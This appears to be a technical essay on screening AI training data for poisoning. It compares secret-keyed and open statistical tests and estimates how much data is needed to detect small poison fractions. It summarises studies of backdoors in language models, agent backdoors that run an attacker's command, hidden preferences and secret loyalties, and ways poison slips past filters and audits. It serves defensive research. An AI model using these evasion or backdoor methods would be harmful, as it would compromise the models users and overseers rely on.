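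The defender could try Naor and Yogev's solution and encrypt every value before testing. A good cipher sends similar inputs to unrelated outputs, so the attacker could not predict where any value would rank.

Suppose the bank did this and recorded amounts so precisely that no two were the same. Encryption would put the reference and new values in random order, whatever the attacker had submitted. The attacker could not influence the Mann-Whitney test, but the test would have no power, because it would reject 5% of batches whether they were honest or poisoned.

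Scrambling works for a Bloom filter because the filter tests for exact matches. An email address that differs from an approved one by a single letter is a different address, so the filter can treat the two as unrelated. A conformance test, however, has to generalise. If the reference data contains transfers of 25 and 27 euros, a transfer of 26 should count as normal even though the bank has never seen that amount. The test must therefore treat similar values alike, which lets the attacker predict part of its behaviour.

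The bank could compromise by sorting amounts into ranges, such as 0 to 10 euros and 10 to 20 euros, and using the key to shuffle the ranges. The test would tolerate new amounts within a range, but an attacker's data would pass about as often as honest data under every key if it matched the honest share of records in each range. The attacker could then do harm by choosing amounts within the ranges. Narrower ranges limit that choice, but they also leave fewer honest records in each range to compare with.

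A similar problem affects tests that compare records with a kernel. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* assumes that when a record changes, its similarity to other records changes at most proportionally. From this, it proves that if an attacker alters each number in a batch by at most a small fixed amount, the test statistic is likely to change only slightly for all kernels in the family at once. So if the key selects the kernel, small enough harmful changes will make little difference to the test statistic under any key.

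Rougher kernels react more strongly to small changes, including the attacker's. The same paper finds that the guaranteed power under attack falls as the kernel becomes more sensitive and as the data has more dimensions, because each small alteration can then do more to hide a real difference. Changing the kernel's smoothness therefore can't remove the problem by itself.

### Whether a richer family would help

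The attack on the polynomial test relies on the test having only 39 equations. A designer could get infinitely many equations by using polynomials with arbitrary coefficients, or the random splines that Cheng and colleagues suggest. Perhaps only data that matches the honest distribution would balance all of them exactly.

But the attacker doesn't need an exact balance, or one that covers every key. Since the family is public, the attacker can draw a few thousand keys from it, construct a harmful dataset that is nearly balanced under all of them, and hope that it also passes under the defender's key. This is likely to work if similar keys give similar results, which is common with smooth functions such as splines. The attacker could use the ensemble attack in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, which adds up the scores of several tests and adjusts the batch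 step by step to lower the total. In one demonstration, small changes to one set of images stopped the tests from telling cats from dogs. The attack almost always defeated several tests used together. Anyone proposing a richer family should at least try this attack, then report how often the resulting datasets pass under keys not used to construct them.

The tester can also use neural networks with random weights. The simplest case is the random Fourier feature, a one-layer network with a cosine in place of the usual activation function. The tester draws a random frequency ω, averages cos(ωx) and sin(ωx) over each sample, and compares the averages. A set of such frequencies could serve as a key, although statisticians developed the method to save computing time, without considering attackers.

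*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2024) shows that for any fixed number of random frequencies, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions that the test flags as different at barely more than its false-alarm rate, no matter how large the samples are. Two different distributions can have identical averages over a whole band of frequencies. If the random frequencies nearly always fall within that band, nearly every key misses the difference.

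The theorem allows both distributions to be chosen, whereas a real defender already has the reference data. Even so, a calculation for N(0, 1) gives almost the same result. Suppose the attacker multiplies the honest density by 1 + cos(10x). The resulting ripple leaves gaps in the data about every 0.63, with twice the usual density halfway between them. At any frequency between −3 and 3, the averages of the two distributions differ by about 10^-11 at most. If the tester draws frequencies from N(0, 1), 99.7% of them lie in that range, and detecting such a small difference would take around 10^22 records. Whether the ripple would harm a model depends on the model, but the test could not rule it out.

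*Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures* (Chwialkowski, Ramdas and colleagues, 2015) gives a partial solution. The test compares how close the two samples are, on average, to a randomly chosen location, measuring closeness with a smooth bell-shaped function. As the location moves, the average for each distribution traces an analytic curve, which is an especially smooth kind. Two different analytic curves can't coincide over a whole interval, so if the distributions differ, a random location reveals a difference with probability 1.

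The theorem shows that essentially every key separates the poison from the reference data, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is, so it isn't enough to meet the first condition. With a bell curve of standard deviation 1, the ripple again produces a difference of at most about 10^-11, which is greater than zero under nearly every key but too small to detect under any of them.

Adding more random features doesn't guarantee detection either. Choi and Kim prove that if the number of frequencies keeps growing with the number of samples, however slowly, the test eventually detects any fixed difference. But an attacker's poison isn't fixed, because the attacker knows how many records the defender will test and can choose a difference too small to detect with that many.

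A security proof would therefore need a guarantee that covers all harmful datasets at a given sample size. Choi and Kim use such a framework, called minimax testing, which limits the chance of a miss for the worst distribution in a class. They note that this is generally impossible unless the class excludes distributions that are too close to the reference. The designer of a keyed test would have to choose a measure of distance and prove that data closer to the reference than some minimum can't harm the model. They would also have to prove that any dataset beyond that minimum fails under nearly all keys.

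The standard theorems also assume that each record is an independent random draw from some distribution. An attacker can instead choose all the records together, as in the exact solution for the polynomial test, so the proof would have to cover individual datasets as well as distributions. The limit for the Miller-Rabin test applies to each composite number separately, but nobody appears to have proved anything comparable for a keyed test of training data.

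## Comparing the keyed test with the same test run in the open

The second condition is that the keyed test stops attacks that the same test would let through if the defender published the key. Cheng and colleagues compared their test only with the plain Mann-Whitney test, which an attacker can easily prepare for. But the family of tests is public in any case, so a defender who gives up secrecy can run every test in it on every batch. The attacker then gains nothing by finding out which tests the defender uses.

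### Running every test in the family

A defender who runs many tests needs a stricter cut-off for each. If 39 tests were independent and each rejected 5% of clean batches, at least one would reject a clean batch 86% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For the 39 polynomial tests, 5% becomes 0.13%, so a test rejects a batch only if the result lies more than 3.22 standard errors from its expected value, instead of 1.96.

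This makes small differences harder to detect. The distance in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size, so the defender needs (3.22/1.96)², or about 2.7, times as many records to have the same 50% chance of detecting a difference with a given polynomial. For an 80% chance, the factor is about 2.1. Much larger families need surprisingly little extra data, as long as the normal approximation holds:

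| Number of tests | Cut-off for each test | Standard errors required | Records needed for 50% power, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 1 |
| 39 | 0.13% | 3.22 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.06 | 4.3 |
| 1 million | 0.000005% | 5.45 | 7.7 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000005% | 6.57 | 11.2 |

Computing time grows much faster, since a billion tests take a billion times as long as one.

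The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary, because many of the polynomials rank values in similar ways. The defender can instead take the most extreme of the 39 results and check how often randomly reshuffled data produces a result at least as extreme. Choi and Kim point out that these permutation tests stay within their chosen false-alarm rate at any sample size.

The open version needs extra data, but it forces the attacker to get past every test at once. The two-value poison at −0.6745 and 0.6745 is balanced under x², so a defender who secretly drew x² alone would usually accept it. The open version also runs x⁴ − x², and on that test the same poison is almost eight standard errors from the expected value.

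The open version does worse on differences near the limit of detection. With 50 records on each side, the x² test detects poison at −1 and 1 about 86% of the time at the 5% cut-off, but only about half the time at the corrected cut-off. The bank's batches of four are too small for any Bonferroni correction, because their lowest possible p-value is about 0.03 and correcting for even four tests would require 0.0125 or less.

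Neither version stops a batch that is balanced under all 39 polynomials. Keeping the choice of polynomial secret doesn't help against that attack, so the defender needs a better family of tests.

### Averaging over all the keys

Some families have infinitely many keys, so nobody can run every test separately. For many of them, a formula can take the average over all keys instead. Suppose that key k selects a function f_k, and that the keyed test compares the function's mean over the reference data with its mean over the new batch. Call the difference D_k. If x and x′ stand for reference records and y and y′ for new ones, squaring the difference gives

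D_k² = mean of f_k(x)f_k(x′) + mean of f_k(y)f_k(y′) − 2 × mean of f_k(x)f_k(y)

Now average over the keys, and write K(x, y) for the average of f_k(x)f_k(y):

E_k[D_k²] = mean of K(x, x′) + mean of K(y, y′) − 2 × mean of K(x, y)

The right-hand side no longer depends on any particular key. It is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with kernel K. Anyone who knows the family can work out K, so an open kernel test uses all the keys at once.

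The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines the statistic as the largest difference in means that any function in a certain class can produce. Here the class consists of weighted mixtures of the keyed functions, with a limit on the sum of the squared weights. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the best mixture weights each key in proportion to D_k, and the resulting difference is the square root of the average above. The open test therefore gets the same result as a defender who picks the best mixture of keys after seeing the batch.

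The bank can use this on the balanced batch of 1, 2, 130 and 140. Let the key be a random frequency ω from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/20, and let the test compare averages of cos(ωx) and sin(ωx). The kernel is then

K(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/800)

Two amounts 10 euros apart have a similarity of 0.88, while two amounts 100 euros apart have a similarity of almost zero. The average similarity is 0.77 within the reference data, 0.49 within the new batch and 0.26 between the two. The squared MMD is 0.77 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.74. Only four of the 70 ways to split the eight amounts into two groups give a value at least this high, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. This is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the plain Mann-Whitney test gave the same batch a p-value of 1. The lower p-value comes from a better statistic and involves no secret.

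With images, the defender also has to choose what to compare. *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting inputs altered to fool a trained classifier, notes that existing MMD detectors compare features, typically from the classifier's second-to-last layer, rather than raw pixels.

Averaging over keys dilutes a difference that shows up under very few of them. The ripple from the previous section, with its gaps every 0.63, is an example. With frequencies from N(0, 1), its squared MMD is about 10^-15, so the open test would need around 10^15 records to detect it. A test with a typical single key would need 10^22, but collecting either number of records is impossible in practice.

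The full calculation is also slow because it compares every record with every other, which takes about 20 billion comparisons with 100,000 records on each side. Choi and Kim prove that for sufficiently smooth distributions, a well-chosen number of random frequencies can match the full test's detection limit, up to a constant factor, in less than quadratic time. A defender who uses only a few frequencies does benefit from hiding them, since an attacker could match the reference data on any short public list. Secrecy then partly makes up for the reduced computation.

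### How well open tests resist attack

An open test has to work against an attacker who knows everything about it. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, the attacker knew even the trained kernels. The paper used an ensemble of six tests, which reports a difference if any one of them does. Before the attack, the ensemble detected the difference every time on all five datasets. Afterwards, it detected only 21% of altered batches on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 43% on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs.

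With a kernel retrained on attacked data, a single open test detected 98% of attacked batches on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. On a synthetic dataset with two mixtures of normal distributions, it detected 61% of batches without an attack but none under attack. The paper suggests that too little training data may be the cause. Retraining can therefore sometimes harden an open test, but a defender has to check the result on the data in question.

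The paper also reports that attacks in these experiments carry over to tests they did not target, so using a secret key to choose which of the six tests to run may not help much.

Newer work on "robust" tests often aims to tolerate bad records rather than detect them. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, a 2024 paper, finds that a standard kernel test usually rejects when 1% or 5% of the records are large outliers. The paper's robust version, set to tolerate 5%, keeps to its false-alarm rate however extreme the outliers are. The paper compares it with two MMD tests that are robust in the same sense. Such a test is useful to a scientist who expects some faulty measurements, but a poison screen with the same setting would, by design, ignore an attacker who wrote 5% of the batch.

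Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study a simpler problem, where the tester knows the two distributions and must decide which one produced the data. The best test for clean data multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the records, and the best test for poisoned data does the same after limiting each ratio so that no single record counts for too much. The limits depend on the poison fraction, and the paper proves that for some pairs of distributions, underestimating this fraction even slightly makes the test no better than guessing.

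### The case for secrecy

Game theory shows when a defender should keep the choice of tests secret. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks and 100 tests, and each test catches a different attack and misses the other 99. The defender can run only ten tests. If the attacker knows which ten, they can always choose an attack that those tests miss. If the defender picks the ten at random and keeps them secret, the attack fails 10% of the time. A defender who could run all 100 would catch every attack and wouldn't need secrecy.

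More generally, let d(k, S) be 1 if test k rejects batch S and 0 if it accepts. A defender who draws test k with probability p_k can guarantee a detection rate of

max over p of min over S of Σ p_k d(k, S)

John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that an attacker who also randomises can hold the defender to exactly this rate when there are finitely many tests and batches. In the example, an attacker who picks one of the 100 attacks at random is caught 10% of the time whichever ten tests the defender runs, so no other way of drawing the tests would do better.

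Secrecy helps in this game because the attacker has to commit to an attack before learning the draw, and because the defender can't run every test. Both reasons apply to the Miller-Rabin test for primes, where the attacker submits a number before the software draws its bases, and a large number has far too many bases to try them all. The second reason doesn't apply to the polynomial test, because a computer can run all 39 tests on a small batch almost instantly.

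The key doesn't have to stay secret for long. The defender can draw it after the batch arrives and publish it once the test is over. An attacker then has no stored key to steal in advance, and an auditor can repeat the test later.

### Inspecting a secret sample

Secrecy is clearly worth having when the defender pays experts to inspect records by hand. Suppose someone delivers a million documents, and an expert needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 83,000 hours, so the defender sends a random sample for inspection. If a fraction ε of the documents is poison, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one poisoned document is

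1 − (1 − ε)^n

If 1% of the documents are poisoned, a random sample of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned document, and the expert needs only about 38 hours to inspect the sample. If 0.1% are poisoned, the defender has to inspect 4,603 documents for the same chance. The size of the whole delivery hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

If the attacker knew which 459 documents the expert would read, they could put all the poison elsewhere and never get caught. With a secret random sample, moving the poison around doesn't help. The defender can publish the sample size, the inspection rules and how the sample is drawn, so the test satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

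This calculation assumes that the expert recognises poison on sight, which would not be possible with the bank's accurate but carefully chosen transfers. If the expert recognises only half of the poisoned documents, the sample must grow to 919. False accusations are an even bigger problem. An expert who wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would flag at least one document in 99% of clean 459-document samples. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole delivery at 5%, the expert can wrongly flag only about one clean document in 9,000. In practice, the defender would have to examine flagged documents more closely before rejecting anything.

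### Attackers who cannot see the honest data

A defender could also keep the honest part of the data secret. Statisticians distinguish an adaptive attacker, who sees the honest records before deciding what to change, from an oblivious attacker, who must decide without seeing them. Both know the defender's algorithm and the distribution of the honest records. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) suggest that if oblivious attackers are weaker, keeping training data secret is a "potential (partial) defense" against poisoning.

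The paper compares the two attackers on one problem. Each honest record consists of d numbers from a normal distribution, and the tester has to decide whether the mean is zero or at least a distance α away from it. The attacker controls a fraction ε of the records. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the tester needs this many records:

- **No attacker:** √d/α²
- **Oblivious attacker:** the largest of √d/α², dε³/α⁴ and the smaller of d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dε/α²
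- **Adaptive attacker:** the larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴

For d = 1,000,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 1%, these come to about 100,000 records without an attacker, 215,000 with an oblivious one and 1,000,000 with an adaptive one. Hiding the honest data from the attacker would therefore cut the number of records needed by a factor of almost five. But the test that achieves this reduction is too slow to run on large problems. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test for the adaptive case. They also give strong evidence that no fast test needs substantially fewer records even when the attacker is oblivious, so a defender who needs a fast test may gain nothing from hiding the data.

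Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove the much more general result that any algorithm that works on n records against an oblivious attacker can be made to work against the corresponding adaptive attacker. The defender collects a larger dataset, lets the attacker see and corrupt it, and then runs the algorithm on a random subsample of n records. As in manual inspection, the defender doesn't need to hide the data, because the attacker can't tailor the poison to a random subsample that the defender hasn't drawn yet.

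Blanc and Valiant conclude that "private data does not afford much more robustness than public data", but the difference in the amount of data needed can still be large. For a method that needs n records, their theorem requires a dataset that grows with n⁴, so 100 records could become on the order of 100 million, before constants and other factors. Some increase is unavoidable. Estimating how many different values a uniform distribution can take, when the true answer is m, requires roughly √m records if an oblivious attacker deletes some of the data and roughly m if the attacker is adaptive.

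The size of the larger dataset can also depend on how many different values a record can take. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) presents a problem, described there as somewhat contrived, with no limit on that number. It proves that a learner can solve the problem when an oblivious attacker adds records, but not when an adaptive attacker does, however much data the learner collects.

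Vallinayagam and colleagues find that the two attackers are almost equally strong when the test decides between two known distributions. Up to a constant factor in the number of records, an adaptive attacker with a poison fraction of 1% is no stronger than an oblivious one with a slightly larger fraction, such as 1.01%. This small difference can still matter, because they also show that a tiny increase in the poison fraction can sometimes multiply the number of records required many times over.

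### Keyed learning

A key can also change how a model learns. In 2019 Francesco Bergadano gave a general definition of this idea, called keyed learning. He was mainly interested in anomaly detectors, such as those used to find intruders on a network. An attacker who can reproduce such a detector can search for an intrusion it will miss, and the key is meant to prevent this.

In ordinary training, the learner looks for a rule f that makes few errors on the training examples, and often adds a penalty for complicated or implausible rules. In keyed learning with a key k, the learner chooses

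f′ = arg min over f in H_k of [Σ over (x, y) in S_k of g(f(x), y) + J_k(f)]

Here x is an example, y is its correct label, and g measures the error. The key determines which rules the learner may consider (H_k), which training examples it uses (S_k) and how it penalises each rule (J_k). A standard cryptographic function expands a short key (256 bits, for instance) into as many secret bits as these choices require. One bit might switch a feature on or off, and the next few might set its parameters.

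Bergadano lists three goals for the attacker: finding an input that the model misclassifies, building a close copy of the model, and recovering the key. The attacker either just watches or submits inputs and sees the model's answers. He mentions attackers who poison the training data but leaves them out of the analysis, so his framework doesn't cover the threat that a keyed conformance test is meant to stop.

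His example has two features, f1 and f2, and eight training examples, half of them positive. The true rule is that an example is positive if f1 is less than f2. A two-bit key decides which features the learner may use. Suppose the key allows only f1. The learner settles on the rule f1 < 50, which is right for 75% of the examples. An attacker who doesn't know the key can guess:

| Attacker's guess | Attacker's rule | Disagreement with the learner |
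|---|---|---|
| No features | Random answers | 50% |
| Only f2 | f2 > 50 | 50% |
| Only f1 | f1 < 50 | 0% with enough examples |
| Both features | f1 < f2 | 25% |

Only one in four of the attacker's guesses copies the learner's model. Using both features gives the attacker the true rule but a worse copy of the model. An attacker who can submit inputs does better. The learner's rule classifies an example with f1 = 40 and f2 = 25 as positive, which rules out both f2 > 50 and f1 < f2. A few more inputs rule out random answers and leave only the correct key.

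The learner gave up accuracy to gain this unpredictability. A learner who used both features in the open would have found the true rule, and the attacker would have had no errors to exploit. Bergadano acknowledges that when there is ample data and the task is learnable, learner and attacker converge on the same correct classifier, and "keyed learning does not work". He leaves it to future research to find tasks where different keys give equally good models that behave differently.

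The error rates of two such models limit how often they can disagree. If they choose between two labels and disagree on a case, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of cases on which they disagree. The rules f1 < 50 and f2 > 50 disagree on half of the examples, so at least one of them has an error rate of 25% or more. Bergadano proves that if every key instead leads to nearly the same model, keyed learning amounts to adding a small random disturbance to a public model.

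A key can still be useful between these extremes if every model is nearly always right and each makes its few mistakes in different places. The Miller-Rabin test comes close, because most composites fail it under almost every base. The designer of a keyed data test would have to show that its errors are similarly rare and scattered, and that running enough of the models in the open to cover those errors would take too much computation.

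## Working out how little poison the test can see

A test whose key is perfectly secret can still miss poison if there is too little of it. The third condition is that a harmful amount of poison is large enough to detect at a false-alarm rate the defender can accept. This depends on the test's power, which a key can't increase.

### Why small fractions disappear

Suppose a fraction e of the new batch is poison and the rest comes from the same distribution as the reference data. Take any feature that a test might measure, scored between 0 and 1 for each record. For the bank, this could be 1 if a transfer exceeds 100 euros and 0 if it doesn't. Poison shifts the expected average of this feature by

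e × (average for poison − average for clean data)

Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the shift is at most e. A key can change which feature the test measures, but the limit is the same for every feature.

The average over n records also varies by chance, typically by something on the order of 1/√n. The test can detect the shift only if e is larger than this noise, so n has to be on the order of 1/e², which means that detecting a tenth as much poison takes a hundred times as much data.

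The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a definite number. For every value x, it compares the share of records at or below x in the two samples, and its statistic is the largest gap it finds. Poison adds at most e to the expected gap. With n records on each side and a cut-off of 0.05, the test rejects if the gap exceeds about 1.36√(2/n), so a gap of e reaches the threshold when

n ≈ 3.7/e²

This comes to 370 records on each side for a poison fraction of 10%, 37,000 for 1% and 3.7 million for 0.1%. The keyed test of Cheng and colleagues has a similar limit. Under any one polynomial, poison can move the expected Mann-Whitney share from 0.5 by at most e/2, and a 50% chance of detection requires at least 2.6/e² records. Combining several polynomials can lower the 2.6, but the number of records needed still grows with 1/e².

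Features that almost never occur in clean data, such as a nonsense word that only the attacker uses, are an exception. Their chance variation is tiny, so the defender only needs enough records to include some poison. About 3/e records are enough 95% of the time. But the defender has to know which feature to look for, and an attacker who knows the family of tests can avoid the rare features it measures.

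### The 250-document study

It takes very little poison to backdoor a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

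The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 means noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion that the largest model trained on. By the Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula, a test would need about 1.4 trillion tokens each of training data and trusted reference data to detect this fraction, over five times the size of the training set. A defender with that much trusted data would have little need for the other 260 billion tokens. Even unlimited reference data would only halve the number of training tokens needed.

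Even this calculation overstates the test's power. It assumes that some score completely separates poisoned tokens from clean ones, and that tokens are independent, although those in the same document are closely related. Counting documents instead of tokens gives a worse result. If the training set had 100 million documents, the poison fraction would be 0.00025%, and the test would need 590 billion documents on each side. Inspecting a secret random sample wouldn't help much either, since a sample of 459 documents would have about a 0.1% chance of including any poison.

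Poison gets harder to detect as training sets grow. A test on all N records can detect it only if more than about 1.9√N of them are poisoned, while the amount of poison an attacker needs stays nearly the same as N increases. With 420,000 poisoned tokens, the test can work only on training sets of up to around 48 billion tokens. In principle, it could detect the poison in the data of the two smaller models (12 and 40 billion tokens) but not in that of the two larger ones (140 and 260 billion).

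A defender can raise the poison fraction by testing each website separately. If all 250 documents came from one site with 1,000 pages, the fraction would be 25%, and about 60 pages on each side would be enough. But an attacker can spread the poison across many sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can place text on many other people's sites through public discussion pages. It also gives a method for estimating how much of that text ends up in training data after crawling and curation, and concludes that such attacks are feasible. One poisoned comment on each of 250 large sites would leave the fraction at every site very small.

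### Whether the number or the share matters

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same for a backdoor that makes an AI agent use its software tools in hidden ways. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and adding clean data didn't prevent them.

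More complicated behaviour seems to need more poison. In its account of the 250-document study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and the study's backdoors did not survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that survived such training and made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned and a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. With a rarer trigger, one run reached 20%. Cutting the poison to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, lowered this to 1.4%, also in one run.

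Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compared a simple behaviour with a complicated one. A backdoor that produced a fixed sentence in response to a fixed phrase worked every time with fewer than 900 training examples. Training a model to favour one politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views, took a file of about 60,000 conversations to reach a success rate of roughly 70%.

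Two other papers show that the number of poisoned examples isn't always what matters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid a preference in ordinary-looking answers and found that the attack's success tracked the share of poisoned answers. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make poison more effective. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect alone, but with 100,000 clean examples added, the model showed the planted behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger. No single poison fraction is therefore safe for every attack, and a designer who claims that a test detects all harmful amounts has to specify the attack.

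### Filtering record by record

A per-record filter tests each document separately, so clean documents can't mask a poisoned one through averaging. However, poison is so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct detections. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and the filter has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it flags about 100,000 clean documents. Even if it catches all the poison, only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. Counting the flags doesn't reveal an attack either, because the number of false alarms varies by about 316 by chance, which is more than the 250 flags the poison adds.

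The defender could discard everything the filter flags, which removes only 0.1% of the data. False alarms then matter much less than missed poison. A filter that catches 60% of the poison would reduce 250 poisoned documents to 100, too few for the gibberish backdoor. But an attacker who expects the filter can submit more. To get 250 through, the attacker would need to submit 2,500 if the filter catches 90%, or 25,000 if it catches 99%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters have to catch nearly all the poison.

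A filter can still help a whole-dataset test by forcing the attacker to submit more poisoned documents. If 25,000 of 100 million new documents were poisoned, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need about 59 million documents in each sample, so the new data would be large enough. The defender would have to test the data before filtering it, and would also need about 59 million clean documents for comparison.

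Language models can inspect far more records than people can, but they also raise false alarms. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets for signs of concern. It gave the top rating to seven conversations when 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five at 6.25% and three at 3.125%. Two of the top-rated conversations were clean each time, so the poisoned share fell from 71% to 60% and then 33%. The counts are very small, but they suggest a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, the model would flag two million clean documents out of 100 million, and at most one flagged document in 8,000 would be poisoned.

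Clustering groups similar records before testing them. If 250 poisoned documents end up in a cluster of 1,000, they make up 25% of it, and the test needs only about 60 records. This works only if the poisoned documents resemble each other more than they resemble clean ones. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their poison and found that plain prose, which gives a filter less to recognise, worked better than text that imitated an agent's conversations.

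### Poison that looks like clean data

A record can be accurate and still be poison, like the bank attacker's large but genuine transfers. Clarke and colleagues trained models to answer requests for a bird species with names from a nineteenth-century book. The poisoned examples all contained the same user name, and their answers were names that have gone out of use. The clean examples had other user names and answers that are still current. All the bird names were real, so checking them for accuracy would not have revealed the poison. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of the models' answers to that user on general subjects sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 72% for one model and 77% for another, but it stayed low for other users.

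The visible content of the data may also be unrelated to the harm. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "student" model sometimes acquires a trait from a "teacher" model, such as a preference for cats, by training on lists the teacher generated, even after a filter has removed everything except numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

How far this works is in dispute. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect was weak when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded if the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) changed between training and use. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile way to pass on behaviour. The original effect also largely depends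 on the teacher and student starting from the same base model.

The attack that Draganov and colleagues developed from this idea does not need a shared base model. A teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, gave short answers to everyday requests, and the researchers removed every answer that visibly referred to the target. Student models from several other families, trained on the remaining answers, still picked up the preference.

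The researchers then tried to remove the poison with filters based on word frequencies and on a language model's judgement. None caught more than 6% of it, even when they told the judging model exactly how the attack worked, and the filters flagged clean data at similar rates. The same kinds of filter caught every record in an older attack that inserted an odd trigger word. Four methods that look for clusters or outliers also failed. After each one, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers to questions about its favourites. Having another model rewrite every answer weakened the attack but did not stop it.

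Clarke and colleagues point out that the same records can be almost harmless in one training set and create a backdoor in another. A filter that examines each record in isolation cannot distinguish these cases, so the defender has to consider the combined training set, including clean data added later.

### What a conformance test can still catch

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula gives a rough idea of which attacks the test can detect. The table assumes that the poison differs completely from clean data on whatever the test measures.

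| Attack | Poison fraction | Needed on each side | Size of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, 13-billion-parameter model | 0.00016% | 1.4 trillion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Agent backdoor, lowest amount of poison | 0.0005% | 150 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Gibberish backdoor, 600-million-parameter model | 0.0035% | 3 billion tokens | 12 billion tokens |
| Agent backdoor, main experiments | 0.1% | 3.7 million tokens | 100 billion tokens |
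| Planted behaviour with 100,000 clean examples added | 4.8% | 1,600 examples | 105,000 examples |
| Hidden preference with a trigger | 50% | 15 answers | 50,000 answers |

Real poison often differs much less from clean data. If its average on the measured feature is only 0.05 from the clean average, the shift is a twentieth as large and the test needs 400 times as much data. For the attack with 4.8% poison, that would be about 650,000 examples on each side, far more than the training set contains.

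Averaging over many answers can help the defender when the poison fraction is high. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of their own poison. It told clean data and four kinds of poison apart with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, and filtering with it stopped only one of the four attacks. But suppose such a classifier flagged poisoned answers 10 percentage points more often than clean ones. If the whole batch were poisoned, the defender could detect the difference by comparing about 370 of its answers with the same number of clean ones, but if only 1% were poisoned, the comparison would need about 3.7 million of each.

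This makes a whole-dataset test most promising for fine-tuning data from a single outside supplier, where an attacker may control much of the batch. The defender would need clean reference answers written in the same style, because otherwise the test might only detect that the new answers are shorter. They would also need a way to find the feature that distinguishes poisoned data without examples of the poison. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining tests of the whole distribution with checks on where the data came from and audits of the trained model.

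Bulk tampering is easier to detect because making a model worse at everything takes much more poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on randomly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. They prove that when the training objective changes smoothly with the poison fraction e, the damage generally grows as e². In that case, halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter and quadruple the data needed to detect the poison, so an attacker could hide only by doing less harm. The language models did not follow this rule exactly, because their damage grew as a non-integer power of e that varied with model size and the stage of training.

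A test can also detect crude insertions, even rare ones, if they contain something that clean data almost never does. Searching each record for the odd feature can find them, as it did for the inserted trigger word, but averages aren't much use for this. The search doesn't need a key, because the defender can publish it and apply it to every record.
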